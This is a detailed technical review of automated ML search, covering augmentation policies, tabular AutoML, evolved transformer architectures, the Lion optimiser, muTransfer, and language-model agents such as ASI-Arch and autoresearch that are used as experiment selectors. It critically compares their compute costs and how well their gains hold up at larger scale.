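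The baseline for ResNet-RS was already a strong design, so its results don't show that architecture is unimportant. Bello and colleagues expect designing networks together with hardware to matter most where resources are tight, as on phones. The search results that lasted were mostly for such settings.

### Data augmentation: from 15,000 policies to none

Augmentation alters training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that a network trains on more varied examples. A policy specifies which alterations to use, how often and how strongly. Over three years, researchers moved from a very large search for policies to methods that needed no search.

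Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, used a controller like NASNet's. A policy had five parts, each applying two operations in sequence. With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities, there were

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

possible policies, and the controller tried about 15,000 for each dataset. The search took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, or about 210 and 625 GPU-days. It cut the best published CIFAR-10 error from 2.1% to 1.5%, a larger step than recent architectures had managed. The team remarked that a different search algorithm, or even random search, might improve the results.

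Others soon found good augmentation policies with far less compute. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 error of 1.46% after 5 GPU-hours of search, compared with AutoAugment's 1.48% after 5,000. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the search would cost $7.50 instead of $7,500. *Fast AutoAugment* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) also reports cutting search time by orders of magnitude with comparable accuracy.

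*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) then removed most of the search space. The method picks operations at random and has only two settings, the number of operations per image and a single strength for all of them. A small grid search can set both. On ImageNet, RandAugment matched AutoAugment's 77.6% accuracy with ResNet-50 and beat it with EfficientNet-B7, 85.0% to 84.4%.

The same paper explains why the larger search had gained so little. AutoAugment had tested its CIFAR-10 policies by training a small network on 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. The best augmentation strength rises with network size and the amount of training data, so a policy tuned on the small task is too weak for the full one. Tuning just two settings directly on the full task worked as well as tuning thirty on the small task.

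*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) dropped the last two settings. For each image, it picks one operation at random and applies it at a random strength. The table gives test accuracy, with a different network for each dataset, and the compute each search needs as a multiple of one ordinary training run.

| Method | Search compute | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 0 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
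| AutoAugment | 40 to 800 | 98.0% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 4 to 80 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 1 | 98.0% | 82.7% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 0 | 98.2% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

Müller and Hutter also tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's settings for one CIFAR-10 network. The best combination reached 96.4% accuracy and took 91 training runs in total to find, while TrivialAugment reached 96.6% with one run.

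Part of TrivialAugment's lead came from wider ranges of augmentation strength. When the team reran the methods in its own code, AutoAugment reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while TrivialAugment reached 83.5% with RandAugment's original ranges and 84.3% with the wider ones. People still chose the operations, and adding others, including blurring and upside-down flips, lowered accuracy on both datasets tested. In object detection, TrivialAugment didn't work without tuning.

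In image classification, nearly all the benefit of learned augmentation came from the variety of image transformations, which random choice also provides. Torchvision's developers included TrivialAugment, which picks transformations at random, in the training recipe they published in 2021.

### AutoML for tables

Tabular data, such as customer records or laboratory measurements, suits automated search well. Models train in seconds or minutes, and several quite different kinds of model may work best. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2013) treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. Given algorithms $A^{(1)}, A^{(2)}, \dots$, each with its own space of settings $\Lambda^{(j)}$, they sought

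$$\min_{j,\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_\lambda,\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big),$$

the lowest average loss over $K$ ways of splitting the data. The space had 786 hyperparameters, many of which matter only if the program picks a particular algorithm. SMAC and TPE can both handle this.

*Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, Klein and colleagues, 2015) describes auto-sklearn, a program with 110 hyperparameters. The 117 tabular problems on which doubled random search did so well used this search space. Auto-sklearn extends Bayesian optimisation by starting from configurations that worked on similar datasets and, at the end, combining many of the models it has trained instead of returning only the best one.

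Combining models is a way of getting more from the same trials. If $m$ models make errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging the predictions of five models whose errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance by 40% compared with a single model. A search that keeps only the best configuration discards the other four models and loses this reduction.

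Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) built *AutoGluon-Tabular* around combining many models, which they found made better use of training time than looking for the best one. By default, the program does no hyperparameter search. It trains a fixed list of models with preset settings, feeds their predictions into a second layer of models and averages the results. In two popular Kaggle competitions, it beat 99% of the human entrants after four hours of training. Many Kaggle entrants put in little effort, so this result doesn't show how the program compares with experts.

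*TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark of 51 datasets, supports the emphasis on ensembles. Ensembles of different kinds of model did best overall. Decision-tree methods were still strong, and neural networks matched them when given more time and when several configurations were combined. Pretrained models excelled on smaller datasets.

The best-known pretrained model is TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial datasets. It takes a new dataset as input and predicts the missing labels, with no training or tuning by the user. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN in 2.8 seconds outperformed an ensemble of the strongest alternatives tuned for four hours. That is about 5,000 times faster, excluding the pretraining, which happens once for all users,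 and none of the speedup comes from choosing trials well, because the user runs no trials.

### Why most researchers still tune by hand

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, two leading machine-learning conferences. In this survey, which Turner and colleagues cited, only 6 or 7% of respondents had gone beyond manual tuning, grid search or random search. Free programs in the 2020 contest were 17 to 22 times as efficient as random search, so a lack of available tools can't be the main reason so few did.

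One explanation is that tuning often gains little over sensible defaults. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues ran several search methods on eight tabular datasets, with five random seeds each (*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, 2026). The table shows the average cross-validation accuracy of the best configuration found so far.

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
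| One fixed default | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian process | 86.3% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

Random search needed more than five trials to overtake a default random forest. After 40 trials, the Bayesian methods and random search performed about equally well. On new data the gains mostly vanished, and on seven of the eight datasets the default was within about a point of all three searches. On the eighth, which involves recognising types of vehicle, the default scored 73.5% and random search 82.4%. Nobody could have known beforehand which dataset would benefit from a search, so skipping it is risky even when the typical gain is tiny.

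In vision, Bello and colleagues gained 3 points from the training recipe, so small gains can't explain the practice there. A shortage of trials may explain more of it. In Rodrigues and colleagues' experiments, both Bayesian methods drew their first ten configurations at random, which is a common default. With that default, a researcher who has the compute for only ten full runs is doing random search, whereas a person can use experience to choose even the first configuration.

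Hand tuning also teaches people about the model. For *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and surveyed others online. The goals they identified included understanding the model better as well as improving its performance. Radosavovic and colleagues similarly complain that architecture search returns a single network tuned to one setting, with no principle to apply elsewhere. Their RegNet straight-line rule worked with more training, larger networks and other types of block.

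Surveys of tuning practice also miss people who use the results of a search without running one. Someone who downloads MobileNetV3 benefits from MnasNet's 8,000 trials but can truthfully report tuning by hand. White and colleagues counted over 1,000 papers on architecture search in about two years, but most users need only the published results of a few searches, as Thomas had argued in 2018.

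## Search when a single training run is very costly, 2019 to 2026

The NASNet search could train 20,000 networks because each took only a few GPU-hours. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, took about 148,000 GPU-days. At the cloud prices listed in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), one such run would cost between $2.6 million and $8.8 million, and 20,000 runs would cost at least $50 billion.

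When a full training run is very expensive, each trial in a search has to be a proxy, such as a much smaller run. Patterson and colleagues cite one automated search that used about as much compute on exploration as on the final training. With that budget, a search could run about a thousand trials if each used a thousandth of the compute of the full run. The trials are useful only if the choices that perform best in them also perform best in the full run.

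Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind these models, by hand in 2017, the same year that another Google team ran the NASNet search. A transformer processes all the words of a text at once and uses attention, a mechanism that lets the representation of each word draw on the others. The searches for language networks at the time could not have found it because, as *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) points out, they had all tried to improve recurrent networks.

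### The Evolved Transformer

So and colleagues started from the transformer and used evolution to modify it. The original transformer was a translation system with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. The search space had one cell for the encoder and one for the decoder, with enough blocks to represent the transformer exactly, and contained about $7 \times 10^{115}$ networks.

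The Evolved Transformer found no faster proxy for the full English–German translation task, which took ten hours per candidate on one TPU. Neither training on part of the data nor stopping very early predicted performance on the full task well enough. The search instead gave promising candidates longer training. The first 5,000 candidates trained for 60,000 steps, and their average score became a hurdle. Later candidates that beat it trained for longer, up to 240,000 steps. Over 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates stopped at the first hurdle, which cut the total from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million, or about 1,360 TPU-days.

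Smaller searches with equal compute show where the gain came from. The table gives the best network's perplexity, averaged over three searches. The transformer had a perplexity of 4.75.

| Starting population | Training per candidate | Candidates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Hurdles | 6,000 | 4.50 |
| Transformer | 30,000 steps | 14,857 | 4.53 |
| Transformer | 300,000 steps | 1,486 | 4.61 |
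| Random networks | Hurdles | 6,000 | 5.23 |

The search ended up well short of the human-designed transformer when it started from random networks, but every version that started from the transformer improved on it. The hurdles added comparatively little to that improvement.

The improvement shrank as the networks grew. With 7 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer led by 0.7 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 based on a translation's overlap with human translations. With about 220 million parameters, it led by 0.2 points.

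Another Google team then found that the Evolved Transformer had no lead. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, with models of about 220 million parameters. The Evolved Transformer scored 26.58 BLEU and the ordinary one 26.62. The evolved design needed 11% less arithmetic per step but completed 12% fewer steps per second. The team used the same training settings for every design, which may have put this one at a disadvantage, since So and colleagues had found that it trained better with a different learning-rate schedule. But most of the other changes, nearly all designed by people, didn't help either.

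Even if the Evolved Transformer's gain was real, its search didn't need so much compute. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes DARTSformer, a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer. DARTSformer's network did slightly better in three out of four runs.

### The energy estimate and amortisation

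The Evolved Transformer became best known for its energy use. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. Patterson and colleagues put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Most of the difference comes from four corrections:

| Correction | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The search used the standard transformer, not the big one | 2.3 times |
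| Each step used an eighth as much text | 8 times |
| Google's chips did more work per unit of energy | 3.3 times |
| The data centre used less energy for cooling and other overheads | 1.4 times |

The first two corrections account for a factor of about 19, and anyone can check them against the original paper, although the details were scattered across several sections. The other two rely on Google's measurements. Patterson's team included all three creators of the Evolved Transformer, so it had an interest in a low figure, but it also had the records. Strubell and colleagues had correctly calculated the TPU time at about 32,600 hours. They had no public data on TPU power use, so they estimated emissions from GPU figures, and that conversion assumed the larger model.

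Some press reports made a different mistake and presented the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. As with the NASNet cell, everyone who trains the network can share the cost of finding it. This is amortisation. If a search uses $C_{\text{search}}$ and reduces the compute for each later training run from $C_{\text{old}}$ to $C_{\text{new}}$, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}}}$$

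runs. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, the search took $2.91 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and the new design reduced a translation model's training from $1.61 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.03 \times 10^{19}$. It would take about 500 translation models to recover the compute.

Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot whose training took 38 times as much arithmetic as the search. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the design in this one model saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced. Their figure implies that an ordinary transformer would have needed 1.5 times as much energy as Meena did, more than the 1.3 times they give for translation. At 1.3 times, the saving would still have been about ten times the search's emissions.

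Small-scale search therefore looks more worthwhile as training runs grow, provided that the gain survives at the larger size. Meena was about 12 times as large as the biggest model that So and colleagues tested, and the lead had already shrunk in that model. If the lead had disappeared at Meena's size, the search saved nothing in training Meena.

### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used evolution to search over programs built from much smaller parts, basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention wasn't one of the building blocks. Random choice does badly in a space like this. Of the random programs as long as the transformer, 78% couldn't train for more than five minutes before becoming numerically unstable. This search, too, started from copies of the transformer.

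The team sought the lowest perplexity after 24 hours of training on one TPU, using models of about 35 million parameters. They trained candidates for up to seven hours as a proxy for the full 24 and used hurdles to stop the weaker ones sooner, which cut the average trial to 1.1 hours. The search tried about 25,000 programs, which took roughly 1,150 TPU-days.

Most of the benefit came from two simple changes. One squares the output of the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, giving $\max(0, x)^2$. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention layers, which combines each position with the two before it.

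The headline result was a speed-up of 4.2 over T5, an earlier Google language model, at about 540 million parameters. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) repeats the figure. But So and colleagues also trained a T5 with three published improvements, and this changes the picture considerably:

| Model | TPU-hours to reach perplexity 13.25 | TPU-hours to reach 12.69 |
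|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 15,700 | Not reached |
| Improved T5 | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

The known improvements alone made T5 3.4 times as fast. Primer's speed-up over the improved version was 1.2 for the easier target and 2 for the harder one. (One of the improvements, the Swish function, had itself come out of an automated search in 2017, though people had proposed the same function earlier.)

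Later evidence for the squared ReLU is weaker still. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested it in a model with 1.2 billion parameters that already had the improved activation function. Average accuracy on 12 language tasks rose from 48.3% to 48.8%. The standard deviation across baseline runs with different seeds was 0.2 points, so the gain looks real on its own, but it wasn't significant after the team corrected for testing 19 changes. They didn't test Primer's convolution.

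### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimiser among short programs that combine 45 mathematical functions to turn a gradient into a change in the weights. The evolutionary search started from AdamW, and each trial trained a small model in under 20 minutes on one TPU. Many programs were equivalent to earlier ones, and recognising these let the team skip about 90% of the training. The whole project still took about 3,000 TPU-days.

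The best of over two million programs from random search was much worse than AdamW. Evolution started from AdamW, so a fairer baseline is a search that could change only AdamW's constants. Given four times as much compute as evolution, that search still did significantly worse. Adaptive choice mattered more in this space than in the spaces of ready-made cells.

The harder problem was that the programs overfitted to the small trials. Scores on those trials kept rising during a search after results on a task about 500 times larger had started getting worse, and in half of 50 runs the decline began early. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times the size of the trials, and kept only those that still beat the baseline. People simplified the winner by hand, removing several functions that made no difference.

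The result was Lion. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $m_t$ a running average of past gradients and $w_t$ the weights, it computes

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big], \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion stores one running average per weight and AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory.

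Chen and colleagues report that Lion used much less compute on some tasks, including up to five times less for pretraining an image model. The gains depended on the training recipe. On ImageNet, Lion raised one transformer's accuracy by 2 points with plain training and by 0.7 with strong augmentation. On language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, it matched the perplexity of Adafactor, a relative of Adam, and had slightly higher average scores on downstream tasks.

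### Optimisers with equal tuning

The re-tests of 2025 were unfavourable to Lion. Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimisers separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the results. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using the same value for both puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. After tuning, Lion and the other optimisers that treat each weight separately performed close to AdamW, with an average speed-up over it of less than 1.2 times.

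The fastest optimisers, such as Muon and Soap, were designed by hand and treat a layer's weights as a matrix. On models below about 500 million parameters, they were roughly 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. So 3,000 TPU-days of search produced an optimiser that is simpler than AdamW and uses less memory, but is no faster than the best hand-designed ones. Nobody has published how much compute the human designers used, so we can't say which approach was more efficient.

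Even careful re-tests rank optimisers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers models from 124 to 720 million parameters, and in its experiments Mars, an AdamW variant, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the smaller batches in those runs, which favour methods that average out noise. They also found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Stopping runs early, which worked well for many hyperparameters, can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong optimiser.

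### μTransfer: tuning a small model for a large one

The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model can be badly wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues introduced μTransfer, which rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay roughly the same across widths.

Consider a unit that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The starting weights are random, with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the terms partly cancel and the sum has a typical size of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Training is different. Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step, and the moves tend to line up with the inputs instead of cancelling, so one step can change the sum by about $\eta n$. To keep both quantities steady as the network widens, we need

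$$\sigma \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \eta \propto \frac{1}{n}.$$

A learning rate of 0.004 tuned at a width of 256 becomes 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. With the original rate, each step would change the sum 16 times as much as it did in the small model, and training might well fail. (This is the rule for the hidden layers. The input and output layers have their own.)

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 168 times as many. The large model beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training it. That is enough compute for about 12 full-length runs of the small model, so the trials had to be short as well as small. The settings were drawn at random, so the whole saving came from using less compute per trial, not from choosing settings adaptively.

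μTransfer has clear limits. The argument above is about width, and for changes in depth, batch size or length of training the method relied on experiments. Regularisation settings such as dropout don't carry over reliably, because the right amount also depends on how much data there is. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the learning rate carried over in most settings but not all. Many teams instead tune models of several small sizes and fit a power law to predict the best settings for a larger one, as Wen and colleagues did for their 1.2-billion-parameter runs.

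### Reshaping models that are already trained

Architecture search is still used for large language models, but mostly after training. A company that has trained a model can search for a version that costs less to run, and each trial starts from the trained weights.

NVIDIA's Puzzle is the clearest example. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes its three steps. People draw up a list of alternatives for each layer, such as a smaller version. The program gives every alternative a score for quality and measures what it costs to run. Then it picks one alternative per layer. In a simple version, if alternative $j$ for layer $i$ has a quality score $s_{ij}$ and takes time $t_{ij}$, the last step is to solve

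$$\max \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for the chosen alternatives and 0 for the rest. With 80 layers and ten alternatives for each, there are $10^{80}$ possible models but only 800 scores to compute. The saving depends on the assumption that the scores add up, so that an alternative which does little harm by itself also does little harm next to other changes. This is a safer bet than the shared weights of 2018, because every layer that stays unchanged has already been fully trained.

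In the original Puzzle work, Akhiad Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA turned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 51 billion. The smaller model generated text 2.17 times as fast on one GPU and kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy. The conversion used 45 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text, about 0.3% of the 15 trillion used to train the original Llama. In 2026, NVIDIA applied Puzzle to Nemotron-3-Super, a model in which many layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The search decided how much to prune the experts in each layer. People had already decided to leave the attention layers alone and to prune a third type of layer uniformly, because the software that runs the model couldn't handle anything else.

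Jet-Nemotron, which Yuxian Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, searches mainly over designs for a model's attention layers. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, which becomes slow for long texts. The team took a trained model, froze the layers between the attention layers, and trained a shared network to find which attention layers could be replaced with a faster type without much loss of accuracy. They then compared several fast types, designed a new one, and tuned its dimensions on real hardware. Their 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat well-known open models of similar size and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast.

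That factor applies to very long texts, where ordinary attention is least efficient. It measures the speed of the finished model, so it isn't comparable with the search speed-ups in earlier sections. People designed the new attention layer, so only part of the gain came from the search. *LLMForge* (2026) applies hardware-aware architecture search to small language models for edge devices, much as MnasNet did for image classifiers in 2018.

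### How far small experiments have predicted large ones

Suppose the loss of a model falls with training compute $C$ as $L = aC^{-k}$. If a new method lowers $a$ and leaves $k$ unchanged, it has the same speed-up at every scale, and a small experiment is enough to measure it. So and colleagues found roughly this pattern for Primer between 23 and 385 million parameters. In general, with subscripts for the old and new methods, the speed-up is

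$$S(C) = \left(\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/k_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1 - k_{\text{old}}/k_{\text{new}}}.$$

Even a tiny difference in $k$ matters over a large range of compute. If $k$ is 0.050 for the old method and 0.049 for the new one, a speed-up of 1.4 falls to 1.16 when compute grows 10,000-fold. Lion's final tasks were over 10,000 times as large as its search trials. A 2% difference in $k$ would be very hard to detect from small, noisy runs.

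Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct recent test. Of their 19 changes, two significantly improved a model with 1.2 billion parameters after correction for multiple tests. They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Of the nine that trained successfully, seven helped and two hurt, each in the same direction as in the smaller model. But the ranking of the seven helpful changes was essentially unrelated to their ranking in the smaller model (a rank correlation of −0.27). Noise probably explains much of this, because the seven had similar effects in the smaller model.

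The other three failed to train, including one of the two significant improvements, which failed with all three random seeds. The team used one recipe throughout, so different settings might have prevented this failure. Still, nothing in the 1.2-billion-parameter results had suggested that training would fail.

A score based on loss can also be misleading. One change to the attention layers raised the smaller model's loss by only 2.4% but cut its average accuracy on the language tasks by 16 points. The searches that produced the Evolved Transformer and Primer ranked candidates by perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss.

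## Language-model agents as experiment selectors, 2023 to 2026

A Bayesian optimiser starts each search with no information about neural networks beyond the list of settings that people give it. A language model's training text includes papers and code about neural networks, so the model can propose a sensible configuration before any trial has finished. It can also write programs, so people no longer have to list the options in advance. In principle, the search space contains anything the model can express as code.

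A language model can also use more of each trial's output than the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the example of a run that fails because its gradients grow out of control. An evolutionary search receives only the bad score and may drop the idea. An agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) can find the cause in the training log, correct the settings and repeat the run.

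A language model usually lacks the numerical uncertainty estimates that Bayesian optimisation uses to choose a trial. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) points out that agents mostly work from text summaries of past trials, without a calibrated model of them.

The first attempts, in 2023, were fairly simple. Michael Zhang and colleagues asked language models directly for hyperparameters. Angelica Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the code of promising architectures, whereas older evolutionary searches had made random changes.

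### ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, ran this kind of search on a much larger scale. Their system, ASI-Arch, looked for better forms of linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of a text rather than its square. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains it and fixes bugs, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The agents can also draw on about 150 notes summarising roughly 100 papers by human researchers.

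ASI-Arch ran 1,773 trials on models with 20 million parameters, using about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per trial. The team retrained about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion, which brought the total to around 20,000 GPU-hours (830 GPU-days). At the largest size, the best design averaged 52.0% on 14 accuracy tests. DeltaNet, the human design that the search started from, averaged 51.0%, and Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 51.4%.

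Much of this lead comes from tests that the search had used. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.5 points on those eight tests, but by only 0.25 on six new ones. Differences of this size may also be partly noise, since Gated DeltaNet, a later human design which ranks above DeltaNet on the team's own scoring scale, scored 0.6 points below it.

The new designs also use more compute. In the team's speed tests, the five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on a fifth to a half more text in the same GPU time.

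Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of record-setting designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of trials, but this does not show that the agents got better at choosing experiments. A program that drew designs at random, with a fixed chance of success each time, would also produce a straight line. If the agents' choices were improving, the line should curve upwards. A random-search control would have been especially useful here, because three-quarters of all the candidates beat DeltaNet in the small trials.

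The team compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that evolves code, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch cut the training loss by 6.4% and OpenEvolve by 0.9%. However, 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid result, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-Arch had about 45 usable trials to choose from and OpenEvolve about ten.

ASI-Arch relied heavily on what people had already published. The team had a language model classify the source of each design idea, and it attributed 52% to human papers and 38% to the system's earlier experiments, and labeled 10% original. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments was higher, at 45%, and the share of original ideas was lower, at 7%.

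Later searches used fewer, larger trials for the same problem. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 agents that was allowed 80 rounds of research and worked on models of about 150 million parameters.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. It lets an agent edit one file of training code. After each edit, the code trains a small language model for five minutes, and the agent builds on the version with the best score so far.

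The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of new text. If the model's total loss on a text of $B$ bytes is $L$, measured with natural logarithms, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2}.$$

Lower is better. Unlike perplexity per word or token, the measure doesn't change when a model splits text into different pieces.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. Together they made training 11% faster on a larger model. At five minutes each, 700 runs take about 2.4 GPU-days. If the gain holds for later training, the search saves as much compute as it used after roughly 25 GPU-days of that training, not counting the compute needed to run the agent. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% improvement on his company's data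 after 37 experiments. Neither figure measures how well the agent chose its experiments, which would require a comparison with random search from the same starting code.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the old neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

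An autoresearch agent's advantages over earlier methods are its knowledge of the field and its ability to make large, coherent changes to ordinary training code. Bayesian optimisation has always learned from earlier experiments, and the searches behind Primer and Lion already explored programs, though they changed the programs at random. Researchers can test whether the agent's knowledge and coding ability let it outperform a good classical optimiser with the same compute.

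### Nine methods on the same task

Within weeks, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues ran this test in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They compared nine methods on the autoresearch task, with five-minute trials, 24 GPU-hours per search and three random seeds per method. Every search started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

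Eight of the nine methods searched a fixed space of 14 hyperparameters, which a program had extracted from the training code. Four of these were classical methods: random search, SMAC, TPE and CMA-ES. TPE favours settings that resemble the best past trials, while CMA-ES draws configurations from a normal distribution and shifts it towards those that score well. The other four were two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation; Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model; and an agent that could only choose values for the 14 settings. The ninth method was an agent that could rewrite the training code, as in autoresearch.

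| Method | Language model | Best bits per byte | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| LLAMBO, public version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Agent editing code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
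| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

TPE improved on the starting score nearly four times as much as random search did. The classical methods also reached the same result as the code-editing agent using Qwen, a mid-sized open model, about four times as fast.

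Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models don't close the gap to the best classical methods. For Claude Opus 4.6 this rests on a difference of 0.0002 between TPE and the code-editing agent. With three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2 + 0.0027^2}{3}} \approx 0.0019,$$

which is almost ten times the difference itself. The two methods tied, and the agent's average was slightly better than those of SMAC and CMA-ES.

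The agent limited to 14 settings hardly searched. Its average step from one trial to the next was about 1/24 as long as random search's, so it stayed close to the defaults for 24 hours. The agent used a mid-sized model with its reasoning mode switched off, and a stronger model might have explored more.

The team attributes much of the ranking to memory failures, but these failures wasted little compute. A trial that runs out of memory ends within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. Most of TPE's lead must therefore come from choosing better among the configurations that work. The hand-set search ranges allowed networks three times as deep as the default. Narrower ranges would probably have helped random search.

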